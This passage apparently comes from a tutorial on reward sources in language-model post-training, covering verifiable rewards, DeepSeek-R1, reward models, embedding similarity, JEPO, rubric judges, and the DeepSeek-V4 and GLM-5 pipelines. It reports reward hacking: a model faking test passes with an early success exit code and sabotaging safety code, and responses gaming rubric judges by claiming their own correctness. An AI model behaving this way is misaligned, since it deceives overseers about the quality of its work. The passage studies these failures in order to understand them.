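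Either way, the program samples reasoning from the policy and makes the reasoning that tended to lead to 408 more likely. The reward update raises the logit for writing out the working by 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.62) = 0.168 and lowers the logit for answering at once by the same amount. The policy then writes out its working more often, even though no demonstration contains any.

The reward depends only on the final answer. For 17 × 24, a response containing the errors 17 × 20 = 350 and 17 × 4 = 58 still reaches the correct answer, 408, and earns the full reward.

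### Verifiable rewards and DeepSeek-R1

Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Bhaskar and colleagues set its objective beside that of RLHF. With the reasoning written explicitly, it is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; (c,\,a) \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\mathbf{1}[a = a^*]\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[a = a^*]$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming tasks, the match becomes a set of unit tests, which run the model's program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. RLHF has $r(x, y)$ in the same place. The policy is still trying out responses and still maximises an average score, and algorithms such as GRPO work without modification. Only the source of the score is different, and since nobody fitted the check to data, its negative is no longer a learned loss.

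The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) lists its rule-based rewards as answer correctness, adherence to the required format, and the results of running code. DeepSeek combined these rewards with GRPO and long written reasoning, and removed the reasoning before evaluating the answer. One version, R1-Zero, skipped SFT and began reinforcement learning from the pretrained model. Bhaskar and colleagues credit this kind of training with producing reasoning that explores alternatives and revisits earlier steps.

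DeepSeek trained the released R1 with both checks and reward models fitted to preferences. It used the reward models for general requests, which have no single correct answer. But Lanchantin and colleagues cite DeepSeek's report among the evidence that a preference-based reward model can lead to gaming and poor results on tasks with checkable answers.

A format reward matters because the program can't check an answer that it can't find. Tang and colleagues subtracted 10 from the reward when a response lacked the phrase that introduces the final answer, and found that smaller penalties made training less stable.

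### Checks compared with reward models

| | Check | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | tasks where a rule or test can settle correctness | any prompt and response |
| Cost | known answers, tests or software environments | human judgements, then one model run per response |
| Typical error | rejects a correct answer in an unexpected form | misjudges unfamiliar text |
| Typical gaming | guessing, or exploiting gaps in the tests | length, lists, flattery |

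The main limitation of checking answers is that it works for only some tasks, even within mathematics. Lanchantin and colleagues removed proofs from their mathematics data because matching a final answer can't verify them. They also removed multiple-choice questions, since a model can pick an option without any useful reasoning. With four options, a random guess earns the full reward a quarter of the time, and training then strengthens whatever reasoning came before it.

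Some final answers are hard to check too. A program that compares text character by character would reject 0.5 when the dataset has 1/2. Mathematical software can recognise that those are equal, but it is less reliable with an answer such as "$x^2 + (a-1)x + 1 \ge 0$ for every real $x$", which has many equivalent forms. For one set of about 22,000 problems, Tang and colleagues estimated that their automatic scorer couldn't verify at least 40% of the answers.

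Checking an answer with a rule can take longer than having a model judge it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* states that rule-based rewards have zero latency, which is roughly true when the rule compares two numbers. *GSAR* (2026), which trains models to operate mobile phones, reports that a rule has to query the device repeatedly to find out what the model has done, and that for most tasks this took longer than asking another model to judge each action.

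In the same experiment, the starting model completed 26.7% of the tasks in AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone use. Training raised this to 32.8% with the rule-based reward and 30.2% with the model-based reward. This is weak evidence that the rules work better, because the gap is three tasks out of 116. The results do suggest that a fairly accurate learned judge can produce much of the improvement that a rule-based check produces.

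Checks can also fail for reasons unrelated to the response. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, notes that the isolated environments where coding agents work sometimes crash. Counting a crash as a wrong answer would push the policy away from good code. The developers therefore record why each attempt failed and exclude the crashes. If more than half the attempts in a group are still valid, they repeat valid ones to fill the gaps. Otherwise, they drop the group.

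Policies exploit checks just as they exploit reward models. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025, studied a model in coding environments that Anthropic knew were open to cheating. The researchers first trained the model on documents that described ways to cheat, such as ending the program early with the exit code for success so that the tests appeared to have passed. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in unrelated evaluations, for example by sabotaging code meant for safety research. Because the researchers supplied the tricks, the experiment provides little evidence of how often a model would discover them unaided. But the cheating arose without a learned reward. Passing the tests was slightly different from writing a working program, and the model learned to exploit the difference.

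### Reasoning first, then a learned score

RLVR changed two things at once, since it replaced the reward model with a check and had the policy write long reasoning before answering. Bhaskar and colleagues separated them by keeping the reasoning and bringing back the reward model. They trained models on about 7,500 real user requests. Each model that reasoned first had a counterpart with the same training but no reasoning. Most models began with SFT on responses from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also supplied simulated reasoning to copy. These are average scores on three chat benchmarks after GRPO:

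| Starting model | Answers directly | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.1 | 35.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0 | 34.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.8 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no SFT | 9.8 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no SFT | 23.5 | 29.0 |

Reasoning helped in every pair, and a smaller evaluation with human judges instead of models also favoured a model that reasoned over its non-reasoning counterpart. So written reasoning is useful for requests such as planning a meal or drafting an email, and training it doesn't require a checkable answer.

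Training on mathematics didn't produce the same ability. Bhaskar and colleagues tested four models of similar size that other groups had trained to reason about mathematics. Their averages on chat and creative writing ranged from 8.2 to 37.4, compared with 42.4 to 54.1 for the four models that had reasoned under the reward model. Some of the mathematics models had learned by copying a stronger model's solutions, so this compares training data as much as rewards.

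The choice of reward model mattered more than the reasoning did. The Llama-3.1-8B policy that reasoned scored 39.0 on chat when trained with a newer version of the same reward model, but only 14.8 with a weaker one called ArmoRM, barely above its 11.5 after SFT. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that a strong reward model can preserve other abilities, but with the stronger of these two, the policy's score on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, fell from 61.1 after SFT to 47.7.

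Reasoning before answering didn't stop policies from gaming the learned reward either. Policies that answered directly overused surface features such as bullet lists, while those that reasoned first developed subtler habits, such as adding lines meant to keep the user engaged.

### Similarity to a human answer

Sometimes a good human answer exists, but many other answers would be just as good. Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, keep the human answer and replace the requirement to match it with a score for similarity. They use an embedding model, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If $E(y)$ is the list for the policy's response and $E(y^*)$ the list for the human one, the reward is

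$$r = \frac{E(y) \cdot E(y^*)}{\lVert E(y) \rVert\, \lVert E(y^*) \rVert}$$

The reward is the cosine of the angle between the embeddings of the response and the human answer, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The policy samples eight responses per prompt, and training makes those closest in meaning to the human answer more probable. A paraphrase can therefore score well, as Goldberg had wanted from a judge that compares meanings. The reward is learned in the sense that the embedding model is a trained network, but nobody has to collect preference data.

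Wang and colleagues compared training on similarity to human answers, as measured by an embedding model, with SFT on the same answers. They used three base models and two datasets of 100,000 examples each. With a small embedding model, their method beat SFT on 9 to 16 of 18 benchmarks. The count of 9 came from the largest base model, which had 32 billion parameters, and rose to 12 with a much larger embedding model. On AlpacaEval, one 7-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 21.0% after SFT, 26.3% after training on similarity and 30.7% after both in turn.

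Much of the advantage over SFT on the 18 benchmarks seems to come from preserving more of what the base model could already do. On MMLU, another test of general knowledge, the Llama model scored 65.4 before any fine-tuning, 57.0 after SFT on one of the datasets, and 65.0 after training on similarity. This fits the finding of Shenfeld and colleagues that reinforcement learning tends to change a model less than SFT does. The difference may also reflect the learning rate, which controls the size of each update and was 30 times higher for SFT on that model. SFT did better where the base model had more to learn. On a programming benchmark, it raised a Qwen model's score from 56.7 to 65.2, while training on similarity with the small embedding model left the score unchanged.

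Similarity in meaning is also an imperfect measure of quality. An embedding model may well place "There was major property damage" close to "There was minor property damage" because both are about the same subject. A response better than the human one would also lose reward for being different. Bhaskar and colleagues report that their preference-based reward clearly beat one based on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference answer, but they didn't test embeddings.

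### Answers too long to check

A proof is correct or incorrect, but comparing it with a reference proof doesn't settle which, since the same theorem can have very different proofs. Tang and colleagues propose a method for such data called JEPO, which needs a reference answer but no check. It returns to the sum over reasoning and maximises the quantity that sampling can estimate:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, c)\right] \;\le\; \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x)$$

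In the multiplication example, the left side is −0.71 and the right side is −0.48. The gap shrinks if the program samples several pieces of reasoning and averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm. The left side rises to −0.58 with two samples and −0.52 with four.

For one sampled piece of reasoning, the update is

$$\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, c)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x) \;+\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, c)$$

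The first term is a policy gradient for the reasoning, and its reward is how probable the reasoning makes the reference answer. The second is ordinary SFT on the reference answer, placed after the model's own reasoning. The method therefore combines reinforcement learning and imitation within one response. Without reasoning, only the second term remains.

Tang and colleagues tested JEPO on three kinds of data with Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters. On problems with short answers, it reached about the same test accuracy as reinforcement learning with an automatic check. On the dataset where at least 40% of the answers couldn't be verified by the scorer, JEPO did slightly better, mainly on those answers. They measured accuracy there with the scorer and, where it found no match, a majority vote over five verdicts from a language model. They also combined the two methods, using the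 check when at least one sampled response passes and JEPO when none does. The combination can learn from groups of responses that would teach GRPO nothing, and it did about as well as the better method on each measure.

Models trained with JEPO assigned higher probability to held-out reference proofs than models trained with SFT. When Tang and colleagues removed the imitation term, performance plateaued at a worse level. They suggest that the reasoning before a proof is only an outline, so the model still has to learn to write the proof. Nobody assessed the proofs the model wrote, so these results don't show that its proofs became more correct. A valid proof that differed from the reference would have received no credit, which is a long-standing objection to training models to match a given answer.

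Their middle experiment illustrates that objection. Reinforcement learning with the check improved accuracy but didn't raise the probability of the dataset's own answers, so cross-entropy didn't show the improvement. The check accepts every equivalent form of an answer, so training could raise the total probability of the correct forms without favouring the one in the dataset.

### Rubrics and judges that write a verdict

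Most requests have no reference answer worth matching. A rubric breaks the judgement of a response into smaller questions about the prompt. For the moon-landing request, the questions might be whether the response says that people walked on the Moon, whether a six-year-old would know the words, and whether it is only a few sentences long. A program can count sentences, but the other two questions need a judge. The reward combines the answers.

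The judge is usually a generative reward model, a language model that writes its assessment instead of returning a number from a linear head. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual design for comparing two responses, in which the model writes a critique and then names the better response. In principle, the critique lets the model identify what matters most for the prompt, such as correct logic over tidy comments in a program. The paper also finds a flaw in how developers train these judges. They reward correct verdicts and expect sound critiques to follow, but with two responses to choose from, a bad critique still leads to the right verdict half the time by chance, just as bad arithmetic can produce a correct answer.

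*PaperGym* (2026), which trains models to write research plans, describes rubric scores as easier to interpret than a single overall score, but notes that the judge has to run several times for each response and that the policy can exploit whatever the judge misses. *AgentOmnia* (2026) reports that running such judges has become a main bottleneck in training.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) lists ways a response can earn rubric credit it doesn't deserve. The response can mention the grading criteria, declare itself complete and correct (for example, "Here is a simple, accurate explanation that any six-year-old will understand"), announce points it never makes, or repeat the rubric's key words without the explanation they call for. To detect these tricks, the researchers have a judge decide whether an ordinary grader would mark each rubric item as satisfied, and whether the response still satisfies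 it once the tricks are set aside. A gap between the two answers is a useful warning sign, although the second answer also comes from a language model that a policy could learn to mislead.

A rubric makes a learned reward more specific, but does not turn it into a check that an answer is correct. Someone has to decide which questions to ask, and good writing may have qualities that no list of questions covers.

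### Rewards in two open-weight models of 2026

One training run can combine both sources of reward. Lanchantin and colleagues mixed their mathematics problems and chat requests, and the resulting model did better on average than models trained on either kind alone. It also did better on chat than a model trained only on chat.

Technical reports on two models with publicly available parameters show how developers divide the work in practice. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and GLM-5 both use GRPO or a close variant:

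| | DeepSeek-V4 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are easy to check | rules or test cases | pass-or-fail scores from judge models or evaluation systems |
| Answers that are hard to check | generative reward model with rubrics | rules, scalar reward models and generative reward models |
| Final stage | distillation from more than ten specialist models | distillation from earlier stages of training |

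A learned model can still score the tasks in the first row, even though they are called "verifiable". GLM-5's reasoning stage covers mathematics, science, code and problems that call for external tools, and the pass-or-fail score can come from a judge model, depending on the domain and the source of the data. Comparing an answer with a known one is much easier than rating an essay, but a learned judge can still be wrong. AgentOmnia falls back on a language model whenever the rule fails to run. For software engineering, GLM-5's developers built more than 10,000 environments in which the outcome can be tested, which gives some idea of how much work it takes to extend checks to more tasks.

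DeepSeek no longer uses reward models that output a single number. For tasks that are hard to verify, the policy judges its own answers, and DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to improve both the answers and the judging. The company reports that this makes scoring robust and needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. It gives no figures to support this and doesn't list the tasks it considers hard to verify. This approach gives up the protection of a frozen reward model, and a model that grades its own answers may miss the mistakes it tends to make. The human annotations presumably guard against this, but only to the extent that a small set covers those mistakes.

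GLM-5's developers kept all three kinds of reward for general tasks such as writing, translation and role-play, because each has a different weakness. Rules are precise but cover little. Scalar reward models give consistent scores and are efficient to train with, but they are easier to exploit. Generative reward models are harder to exploit, but their scores vary more between runs. The report doesn't give the relative weights of the three. According to the report, optimising only on model-written responses led to verbose, formulaic prose, so the developers added responses by skilled human writers as examples of style, even though a learned reward is supposed to be most useful at this stage.

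Neither model finishes with a reward. DeepSeek first trains separate specialists, for instance in mathematics and in coding, with SFT and reinforcement learning. It then trains one final model, the student, to match them by minimising

$$\sum_i w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i})$$

where $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. The student writes its own responses, and at each token the program compares the student's probabilities with those of the relevant specialist. This is imitation, with a target for every token as in SFT, but on text that the student has written itself. The rewards, learned or checked, reach the final model only through the specialists they helped to train.
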